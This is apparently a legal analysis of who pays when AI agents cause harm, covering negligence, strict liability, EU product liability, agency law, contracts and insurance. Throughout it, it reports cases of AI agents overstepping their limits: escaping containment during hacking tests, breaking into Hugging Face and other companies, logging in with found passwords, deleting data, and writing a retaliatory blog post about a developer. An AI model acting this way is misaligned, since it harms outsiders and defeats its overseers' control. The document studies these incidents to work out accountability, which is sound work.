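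This could change if the shop owner saw the agent at the login page with somebody else's password and told it to carry on, because she would then have intended the access. The rival could then sue her under (a)(2) for the price file and under (a)(5)(C) for the outage, even if she never expected the site to go down. Keeping the file after learning where it came from would not by itself make the earlier access intentional, but sending the agent back for an updated copy would be a new, intentional access.

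If the provider had received several complaints about its agent logging in with found passwords and had done nothing, the rival could argue wilful blindness. But the provider could know that its agent sometimes does this without knowing that it was doing it to this rival, so a court might hesitate to call the provider a hacker. The complaints would help the rival much more in a claim that the provider had failed to take reasonable care, because the rival would not have to prove that anyone meant to get in.

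## Negligence, dangerous activities and defective products

A company may have to pay for damage its agent causes by entering someone else's computer, even if nobody intended the intrusion. The victim can argue that the company was careless, that its activity was so dangerous that it must pay however careful it was, or that it supplied a defective product. The main difficulty with these claims is usually the kind of loss the victim suffered. Agents in 2026 mostly copied data, interrupted services and took up people's time. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, protects people against injury and physical damage much more readily than against such losses.

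### A stranger's claim in negligence

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Harm of that general kind must also have been foreseeable, and the damage must be of a type the law compensates. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the US today.

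Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including damage to property, ordinarily owes a duty of care to the people at risk, even strangers with whom they have no contract. Hugging Face's claim would therefore not fail just because it had no role in OpenAI's test. The duty can extend to what a criminal does with a dangerous thing. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had to guard against somebody stealing it and using it to kill. An agent that escapes from a test is in one way a simpler case, because the harm doesn't depend on a thief's actions.

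On breach, Zick points to OpenAI's deliberate choice to switch off safety filters and run models capable of attacks in an environment that failed to contain them. In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear* (2026), the security adviser Anna Collard argues that "misconfiguration", the word several companies used for their open internet connections, may be evidence of a breach rather than an excuse. According to Lawfare, courts tend to treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of carelessness. Anthropic's list of practices for outside testers, such as checking every time that a test is isolated, could therefore be used against a company that ignores it.

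A victim often can't find out what went wrong inside an AI company. Hugging Face is unusual in having a long technical report from the company whose agents attacked it. A doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that would not normally happen without it. Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop a similar rule for AI, so that a claimant who proves that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The company could still try to show that it had been careful.

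The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. OpenAI had left its monitoring off when its agents broke in, but the break-in might have happened anyway, so these facts alone don't prove causation. To help prove it, Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's own estimate that its later monitoring system would have raised an alert more than a day earlier. Causation is harder to prove when the complaint is that a developer did too little testing, because nobody can be sure what more testing would have found.

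The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will often keep claimants from proving causation. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax this requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for instance, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. Weil's objection is weaker for escapes from tests than for most AI harm, because nobody has to understand a model's inner workings to see that it could not have reached a real company if its connection had been closed.

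### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution's burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, *B* should be compared with the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

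Suppose the provider of the shop owner's browsing agent handles one million tasks a year, and the chance that a task ends like hers, with the agent logging in with a password it found and causing someone else a $60,000 loss, is 1 in 100,000. The provider should expect ten such events a year, with a total loss of $600,000. Suppose also that it could block the agent from logging in with passwords its user didn't supply, and that this would cost $150,000 a year and prevent 90% of the events. Leaving out the block would be careless, because it would save outsiders $540,000 a year, more than it costs the provider.

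The burden includes the loss to legitimate users as well as the price of the software. If the block wrongly stopped 50,000 legitimate logins a year, each worth $10 to a user, it would cost another $500,000. The total burden of $650,000 would exceed the $540,000 saved, and the provider could reasonably do without the block. A claimant would then do better to propose a block that stops fewer legitimate logins.

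The 90% figure also matters for causation, because a block that would have prevented nine events in ten would probably have prevented this one. If the block prevented only 40% of events, it would still save $240,000 at a cost of $150,000, so leaving it out would still be careless. But there would be only a 40% chance that the block would have spared the rival, and the ordinary rule requires the rival to show that this was more likely than not. Unless the court relaxed that rule, the provider could avoid liability to every victim despite its carelessness.

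Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is still useful for identifying the facts the two sides are likely to argue about.

### When nobody knows the probability

The 1 in 100,000 probability is the least certain number in the example, since nobody has published a rate for agents doing everyday work. In the table, only that probability changes.

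| Chance per task | Events a year | Expected loss | Loss the block prevents | Is the $150,000 block worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $6,000,000 | $5,400,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $600,000 | $540,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 360,000 | 2.8 | $167,000 | $150,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $60,000 | $54,000 | No |

The provider would be careless at any rate above 1 in 360,000, so a claimant needs to prove only that the rate was above this level, not its exact value. The lowest plausible rate calculated earlier from Anthropic's tests, 0.4 per 100,000 (1 in 250,000), would be high enough. But those were hacking tests, so a court would have little reason to apply their rate to price comparisons.

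Not knowing the rate is a poor excuse for doing nothing, because the provider can still estimate the expected loss. Suppose it thinks that rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are equally likely. The average rate gives 37 events a year, and the provider could expect the block to prevent about $2 million of loss. The highest of the three rates accounts for most of that figure. The size of the loss is also uncertain, and rare large losses can raise the average in the same way. If one event in a thousand cost $60 million, the average loss per event would roughly double.

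A provider that is unsure could also pay for a study. If it would cost $20,000 to search the agent's logs for times it logged in with passwords it had found, failing to search may itself be careless.

### Published incidents and foreseeability

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected harm of that general kind. The defendant need not have predicted the details, so the fact that OpenAI's agents used previously unknown weaknesses would not help the company much. Tucker quotes Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who expects the argument to depend on what companies knew about their models and which guardrails existed.

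What a company should have foreseen depends on when the incident happened. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures, so Google could argue that it had no public warning of this danger. Agents in a test involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website in October, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed similar incidents. Anyone running such a test by then would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

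A company can learn of a risk from its own records before the risk is reported in the news. An escape was foreseeable to OpenAI by the restart on 7 July because its staff had already seen agents reach the internet, although the public did not know this.

Under the Hand formula, each published incident raises the probability of harm that a reasonable company would assume. It may also lower the burden of precautions, since the companies involved have described which ones work. A company that knows of a serious risk and ignores it may have to pay punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish.

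This gives companies a reason not to look for problems or publish what they find. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of relying on lawsuits to make AI safer, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its test records and published what it found, which a company that thought only about lawsuits might not have done.

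### Purely financial loss

Even a victim who can prove carelessness may recover nothing for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury to the victim's own body or property. US courts generally don't recognise a duty to avoid causing strangers this kind of loss. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area.

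The usual justification is that financial losses spread without a natural limit. If an agent takes down a payment service for an hour, thousands of shops lose sales, and so may their suppliers. A second argument is that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance. This is less convincing when agents break into strangers' systems, because the victim had no chance to negotiate with the company responsible.

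The rule is a serious obstacle for the car rental firms in the PocketOS case because they mostly lost time and business, and the deleted volume belonged to somebody else's hosting account. They could argue that the booking records were their property, but courts have not settled when lost data counts as damaged property. Hugging Face is in a stronger position because agents took control of at least one of its machines and it had to rebuild several. It can more easily recover what it paid investigators if the court treats that expense as a consequence of the damage.

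Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gap a "remedial black hole". A human sales agent who defrauds a customer commits a tort. If a carelessly made AI sales agent does the same, nobody can sue the agent, and the developer may owe no duty because the customer lost only money. Ramakrishnan proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

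This proposal would suit the Hugging Face attack, since a person who did what the agents did would be a criminal, but courts would have to extend the duty from released agents to agents being tested. It would also limit liability, because most accidents that cost strangers money don't resemble crimes. It fits the PocketOS deletion less well, because the agent used its own user's token on its own user's volume, which looks more like a blunder than a crime. For such cases, Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the model's behaviour violated clear expectations of safety. Courts have not yet adopted either proposal.

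### When interference with a computer counts as harm

The leading case on harm to computers concerns another tort, trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff, and Intel asked a court to stop him. Intel lost by four votes to three in the California Supreme Court, which held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that an electronic communication is not a trespass if it "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning". The emails' content had distracted Intel's employees, but Internet Library, a digest of internet cases, notes that the emails had neither slowed nor disrupted Intel's system.

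The result is different when the activity burdens the computers. Mondaq contrasts Hamidi's emails with earlier cases such as *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), where automated visits had placed a real load on the systems. Bidder's Edge collected auction listings for its users to compare, which is close to what the shop owner's agent was doing.

Copying files, like the conduct in *Hamidi*, is not enough on its own to support a claim. The California Court of Appeal (2022) found no injury that could support a claim that three insurance companies and two investigators had copied two people's electronic litigation files from another firm's computer system, even though the files were confidential.

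Trespass to chattels requires intentional interference, so it is no easier to use than the hacking statutes for a victim who can't show that anyone meant to intrude. *Hamidi* matters in negligence because a court deciding whether an intrusion caused property damage may well ask whether it impaired the computer, which was the question in that case. The hypothetical rival could then point to the three-hour outage as impairment and to its lost sales as a result. If the agent had only copied the price file, the rival would have little impairment to show.

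Several of the real intrusions also raise the question of whether there was enough damage for a negligence claim. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company that shared the fictional target's name, it deleted a user account and carried on until the system stopped responding, which is probably enough damage. Where a model only read data and the owner noticed nothing, an ordinary negligence claim would probably fail, however careless the test had been.

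### Dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities

A negligence rule also leaves victims without compensation when the company took reasonable care. In the price-comparison example, one event a year still gets past the block. If preventing that event would cost more than $60,000, the provider isn't negligent, and the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability, the provider would pay for that event too. It would still have reason to install the block, which costs $150,000 and avoids $540,000 in compensation.

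Under the old rule of strict liability for wild animals, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it inflicts, however strong the cage was. A dog's owner is traditionally strictly liable only if they knew that this particular dog was dangerous, although many US states now have stricter dog-bite statutes. Nelson told Tucker that a company in this position might be like someone who "owned a tiger" and put no lock on its cage. That is a negligence argument, because it blames the owner for the missing lock. The dog rule may be a closer comparison, since several developers now know that their own models attack outside systems, but a court would still have to extend it from animals to software.

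The rule for abnormally dangerous activities has a better chance. It grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Courts now apply it to activities such as blasting with dynamite and storing explosives in populated areas. Many of them use six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law:

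- how great the risk of harm is;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- whether the activity is common;
- whether the place is suitable;
- whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its danger.

The newer *Restatement (Third)* sets a simpler and stricter test. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

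### Whether hacking tests are abnormally dangerous

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack is a perfect example of why advanced AI should be treated as ultrahazardous. AI companies themselves say that their models' hacking skills are growing quickly and that guardrails will always be imperfect, so some danger to other people's systems remains whatever the companies do. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care while the research is still changing. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) had already argued that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they don't know what it can do.

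In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. In a 2026 manuscript he adds that negligence can't deal with behaviour nobody knows how to prevent, because it focuses on whether a company left out some precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find that doing something at all was careless if it couldn't be done without unreasonable risk. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a company that released a model it knew it couldn't control.

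Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a company pay for all the harm its models cause while much of the benefit goes to other people. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused medical information, for example, would have its model refuse to answer useful questions. Weil replies that governments could subsidise the useful kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan thinks such a subsidy would have to be impossibly precise, because a developer with generous general funding would still want to suppress every answer that might lead to a claim.

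This objection is weaker for hacking tests than for released models. The public benefits from learning what a model can do, but it gains nothing from an accidental connection between the test and a real company. Strict liability would encourage developers to prevent such connections. It might also lead companies to test less, which would be bad if they then released models whose abilities they didn't understand.

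Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability gives a company no financial reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. For example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model, each with a 1% risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with one and $5 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, choosing the safer way might persuade a jury that it had been careful. None of the 2026 break-ins came close to this scale, so the argument has little bearing on them.

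Existing doctrine is a bigger obstacle. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, whereas these attacks mostly involved data and money. Ramakrishnan adds that models with dangerous abilities are spreading, so developing them may soon be too common to qualify. He also notes that courts usually impose this liability on the user of a dangerous thing, not its seller. This doesn't protect a company testing its own model, because the company is the user.

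The factor about reasonable care makes strict liability harder to argue when an accident was easy to prevent, although the same fact strengthens a claim in negligence. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of Anthropic's reported incidents. The argument for strict liability is stronger against OpenAI because its agents broke out through unknown weaknesses, though OpenAI had also had warnings. A court following the present rules would probably treat both as negligence cases.

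A legislature could change the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) proposes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties from a bioweapon or crippled infrastructure. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably be too small to qualify.

### Defective products in American law

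Product liability falls on businesses that sell or distribute a defective product. A product can be defective because something went wrong when it was made, because its design is unsafe, or because it lacks a proper warning. A claim about an agent is most likely to be based on its design. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect, and others ask whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. California's jury instruction for the second test favours claimants because, once they show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

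A coding agent that can delete a disk without asking anyone plausibly has a design defect, since requiring confirmation would be easy. Other failures are harder to describe this way. Ramakrishnan points out that developers discover a model's behaviour through training more than they design it. If the failure was too little testing, or an employee missing an alert, asking a jury to imagine an "alternative design" only adds confusion.

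Courts also disagree on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim to go ahead after treating an AI chatbot as a product. The case later settled. A Missouri appeals court also treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in 2025. In 2023, however, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal court in the same state held that some of their features were.

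American courts have long let bystanders sue over defective products, for example when a defective car hits someone else's. If an agent damaged a stranger's computer, the owner could rely on the same rule. But product liability covers injury and damage to other property, and like negligence it generally excludes purely financial loss. If the agent counted as a product, the rental firms would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still face that exclusion.

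### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) will soon settle the question of software in European law by treating it as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, and manufacturers are liable for defective products without proof of fault. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

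A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release, and the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Warnings alone don't make an unsafe product safe. Unless the country concerned has removed the defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though published incidents make this harder to prove.

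The European Union has also made claims easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage, without explaining how the AI works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

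However, only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. The limit on data is stricter than the one on property. If an agent wrecks a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, the laptop is covered but the work files on it are not. Purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim.

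The table shows how these limits would apply to victims like those in the documented cases, assuming the harm occurred in the EU and a product covered by the directive caused it.

| Victim | Could they claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whose only copy of their family photos an agent deletes | Yes | Personal data destroyed |
| The same person with a free backup | Probably not | No financial loss if recovery costs nothing |
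| PocketOS and the car rental firms | No | Companies, and professional data |
| Jason Lemkin | No | Business contacts, later recovered |
| A driver whose car wasn't ready | Probably not | Inconvenience and financial loss only |
| A Hugging Face user whose private file agents copied | No | A leak, which data protection law covers separately |
| Scott Shambaugh | Only for medically recognised psychological harm | Damage to reputation isn't covered |

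The directive would help almost none of the known victims. It will help most when consumer agents start to destroy people's personal files or cause physical harm.

The new rules also apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive unless a later update substantially changes them, in which case the modified version counts as a new product.

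Each member state must also pass its own law to implement the directive by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). If a country misses the deadline, a victim there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough for them to treat software as a product. A victim therefore needs to check national law as well as the directive.

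Businesses will have to rely on national rules about fault, which differ considerably. French law has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss, for example, whereas the main German provision on negligence protects listed interests such as health and property. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that it was abandoned in early 2025.

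### Whether a test model is on the market

American product liability requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI had not supplied to anyone, and Ramakrishnan uses the attack as an example of harm that product liability doesn't cover. He takes the same view of a developer that gives a model to a trusted outside party only for testing, so product liability probably wouldn't cover a test run by a contractor such as Irregular either.

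GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out the rest of the attack, was on sale at the time. But OpenAI was running the copies that attacked Hugging Face internally with their filters off, and no customer had received the model in that form. A claimant would have to argue that the model as sold was defective, and that switching off the filters only revealed the defect.

The European Union's directive leaves slightly more room for liability. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. It also covers products "put into service", meaning first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity without having been placed on the market. If a developer's Paris office used an unreleased model for its daily programming, and the model wiped a stranger's personal files, the directive would probably apply.

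A claim is weaker if the model was being tested to decide whether it was safe to release, because the developer could argue that it was not yet in service. The directive makes this a defence, so the developer would have to prove it. A claimant could answer that a test which reaches the internet affects outsiders in the same way as ordinary use. Even if a court agreed, the developer could still escape liability by proving that it had never used the model in the EU, which should be fairly easy if it ran the test only on computers in the US.

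## Dividing the loss between developer, deployer, user and contractor

An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. If that rule covered AI agents, the rival in the price-comparison example would have to show only that the agent wronged it while working for somebody, not that any human was careless. Whoever pays the rival may then be able to pass the cost on through a contract, a claim against another wrongdoer or an insurance policy.

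### Detours and frolics

Lawyers call the employer's liability respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It is the most familiar kind of vicarious liability, and it applies only if the employee committed a tort within the scope of employment. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, employees act within that scope when they do assigned work or anything else that is subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow a course of their own that they don't intend to serve the employer in any way.

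In the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian, possibly after going out of his way to visit a friend. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian.

An employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden. The London General Omnibus Company had told its drivers not to obstruct other companies' buses, but one driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), the judges upheld a verdict against the company because the driver could still have been doing the company's work, though badly and against orders. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) likewise says that principals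 in general may be vicariously liable even when an agent deviates from instructions.

The scope of employment is therefore much wider than an agent's task scope. An agent that breaks into a system to finish its task has left its task scope, but it is much like the omnibus driver. The shop owner's agent logged in to get the prices she had asked for, and most of OpenAI's agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how their own test was scored. If employees had done these things, a court would probably have called them detours.

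The blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh is a harder case, because retaliation seems to serve nobody's business. But in *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), the California Supreme Court held a building company liable when its carpenter threw a hammer at another firm's worker, because their quarrel was about the job. The dispute between the agent and Shambaugh was also about the agent's job, which was to get code accepted.

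### The missing wrongdoer

The main objection to treating an AI agent like an employee is that a legal agent must be a person, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. A comment in the Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The omnibus driver breached a duty of care he owed to other road users, and his employer was liable for that breach. Software owes nobody a duty, so it commits no breach for which an employer could be liable.

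*AI Agents are not ready* adds the practical objections that the threat of liability can't deter an agent and that, when several companies supply parts of a system, it is hard to establish which part caused the harm. The deterrence objection is weaker than it looks, because employer liability also aims to make the employer more careful, and an AI company responds to costs like any other business.

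Scholars keep comparing AI agents to employees because employer liability could fill a gap in negligence, which generally covers only foreseeable harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI systems can act in ways that their developers and deployers neither programmed nor could entirely foresee. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer could not have foreseen it.

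One reply to the objection is that the law can find intent without a mind. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay point out that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations. But a corporation's intent normally comes from a human who works for it, so this reply has the same difficulty as a hacking claim.

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) uses employer liability as a model for strict liability for AI accidents, so nobody would have to decide whether the software did wrong. But this goes further than employer liability, since an employer doesn't pay for an accident that the employee could not reasonably have avoided.

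*Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from a narrower rule in the Restatement, which makes a principal liable for a tort that it authorised or ratified (approved afterwards). It suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but does not claim that agency law already applies to them directly. Under such a rule, the shop owner would not be liable for the login when it happened, because she hadn't authorised it. She could become liable if she learned how the agent had got the price file and still used the file.

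Brady writes in *Beyond Respondeat Superior* that the law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat a company's AI more like an employee than a tool. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes updating agency law step by step, on the grounds that nobody can foresee every complication and design a complete system in advance.

The most workable version would probably base liability on whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if an employee had done it. Logging in with a stranger's password and taking down the site would be a fairly clear case. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty uses a similar comparison, but the victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless. All of these proposals would be new law, and a victim who sues today can't count on a court adopting one.

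A victim could instead claim that a company was negligent in choosing or supervising its agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* classes such claims as primary liability, because they concern the company's own conduct. The claim doesn't depend on the agent being a person, but the victim must prove that the company was careless.

### Which party is the employer

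Even if a court accepted the analogy between an AI agent and an employee, it would have to decide whom the agent was working for. An employee usually has one employer, but an agent could be working for its user, its deployer or its developer.

Courts face a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. In a 1946 British case, *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith*, a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a cargo-handling firm, and the driver injured a man. The House of Lords held the authority liable because the firm could tell the driver which cargo to move but not how to work the crane. A clause in the hire contract describing the driver as the firm's servant did not change the result.

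The shop owner is in much the same position as the cargo-handling firm. She chose the job but had no say in how the agent would deal with a login page. The agent's provider controlled that through the agent's standing instructions, tools and safety checks. A user who writes those instructions and runs the agent on their own computer, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, looks more like the employer.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was less definite in September. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, he rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw. The control test gives such a user a reasonable defence.

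### Contracts and promises made by software

The law is clearer about who is bound when a program makes a deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knows about it. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises these contracts if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

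If the shop owner asked her agent to buy 20 chairs and it ordered them, she would have trouble avoiding the contract by arguing that the software had placed the order. If it ordered 2,000, the statutes do not settle whether the order is attributable to her. Anthropic has told investors that it is uncertain when an agent's action binds whoever deployed it, Free Press Journal reports.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it incorrectly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

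The decision is good evidence that a tribunal will not let a company blame its own software. But the tribunal based its reasoning on the relationship between an airline and its customer, and on Moffatt's reasonable trust in what the chatbot told him. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and had not relied on anything OpenAI's agents said. The electronic-agent statutes don't help Hugging Face either, because they govern transactions and a break-in is not a transaction.

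*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that how agency law treats outsiders depends largely on what they knew about the relationship between principal and agent. A seller who receives an order can check who sent it, but the owner of a hacked server never dealt with the agent.

A case involving the employment-software company Workday is also less useful as a precedent than it seems. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. But Workday itself is a legal person to which employers can delegate work, so a court can apply agency law to the company without deciding whether its software could be an agent.

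### Terms of service

Contracts determine much of how a loss is divided between a user and the company that supplies the agent. Most suppliers limit what a user can claim. OpenAI's terms for individual users, effective December 2024, capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms had the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. Its 2025 business terms set the cap at 12 months of fees.

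If the shop owner paid $20 a month, these consumer terms would limit her claim to $240 against OpenAI or $120 against Anthropic. Either sum would cover less than 1% of her loss if she had to pay the rival $60,000.

Some terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss. OpenAI's 2024 terms required any business using the service to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims arising from that use. Suppose the provider of the shop owner's agent used the same wording, and the rival sued the provider and won. The provider could demand the $60,000 from the shop owner, although she could claim at most $240 from the provider.

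A court might not enforce that demand. In California, a general indemnity usually doesn't cover losses caused by the indemnified party's own active negligence unless the contract clearly says it does. If the provider was held liable because it failed to block the agent from logging in with passwords it had found, the shop owner could argue that the clause doesn't cover that failure. The California Supreme Court also restricted liability caps in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), holding that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury.

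Indemnities from supplier to customer tend to cover risks other than harm caused by an agent acting outside its task. Anthropic's business terms promised to defend customers against claims that their use of its models infringed intellectual property. That promise would not help a customer whose agent had broken into another company.

None of these terms binds the rival, which never agreed to them. PYMNTS quotes Frankfurt Kurnit's advice that allocations between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The rival could therefore sue the provider for the full $60,000, just as the injured man in Liverpool could sue the harbour authority despite the crane contract. Some victims have a contract with someone in the chain. The car rental firms had one with PocketOS, and its terms could limit their claim against PocketOS, but not a claim against the companies that supplied the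 agent or its model.

### Contractors and shared fault

A company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, because it doesn't control how the contractor does the work. But it is liable for its own carelessness in choosing the contractor or in any part of the job it kept under its control. It may also be liable for the contractor's negligence if the work is especially dangerous without particular precautions.

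Anthropic would have trouble using the general rule to avoid liability for the break-ins during exercises built by Irregular. Hacking tests are plausibly work that needs particular precautions, and Anthropic made some of the important decisions itself. It told the models that they were offline and ran them without its usual safeguards. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. A victim could therefore sue Anthropic for its own carelessness and Irregular for leaving the connection open.

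When several defendants have caused one loss, a jury can divide the fault between them in percentages. Suppose a break-in during a test costs the victim $300,000. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the contractor and 40% to the developer, but the contractor can pay only $50,000.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as repairs and lost sales, so the victim can collect the full $300,000 from the developer. The developer can then sue the contractor for its $180,000 share (a claim for contribution), but it recovers only $50,000 and so bears $250,000. In Florida, each defendant in a negligence case owes only its own share. The victim would get $120,000 from the developer and $50,000 from the contractor, and lose the remaining $130,000.

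The choice between these rules matters a lot when a wealthy developer relies on a small testing firm. Joint liability gives the developer a reason to check that its contractor is competent and insured. An indemnity in their contract could shift the loss to the contractor, but only up to the amount the contractor can pay.

The jury can't assign a percentage of fault to the agent itself. California's AB 316 rules out the autonomy defence but expressly allows evidence about the fault of other people and companies. Defendants are therefore likely to blame one another, and sometimes the victim. If the rival had carelessly published its own password and the jury assigned it 20% of the fault, its award would fall from $60,000 to $48,000.

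A court needs to know what happened inside the test to divide fault fairly, and the parties that ran the test hold most of the records. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their contracts with model providers and testing firms require notice when an incident in a supplier's environment reaches their own. A third party with no such contract depends on someone choosing to tell it about the incident.

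### Insurers and the exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that a cyber policy might cover a data breach involving an AI system, while a technology errors policy might cover liability for faulty software. Insurers increasingly address AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to include it.

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which many businesses buy to cover injuries, property damage and certain other claims by outsiders. Jones Day (2026) quotes the wording as excluding loss "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers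 have moved from discussing AI exclusions to putting them into contracts.

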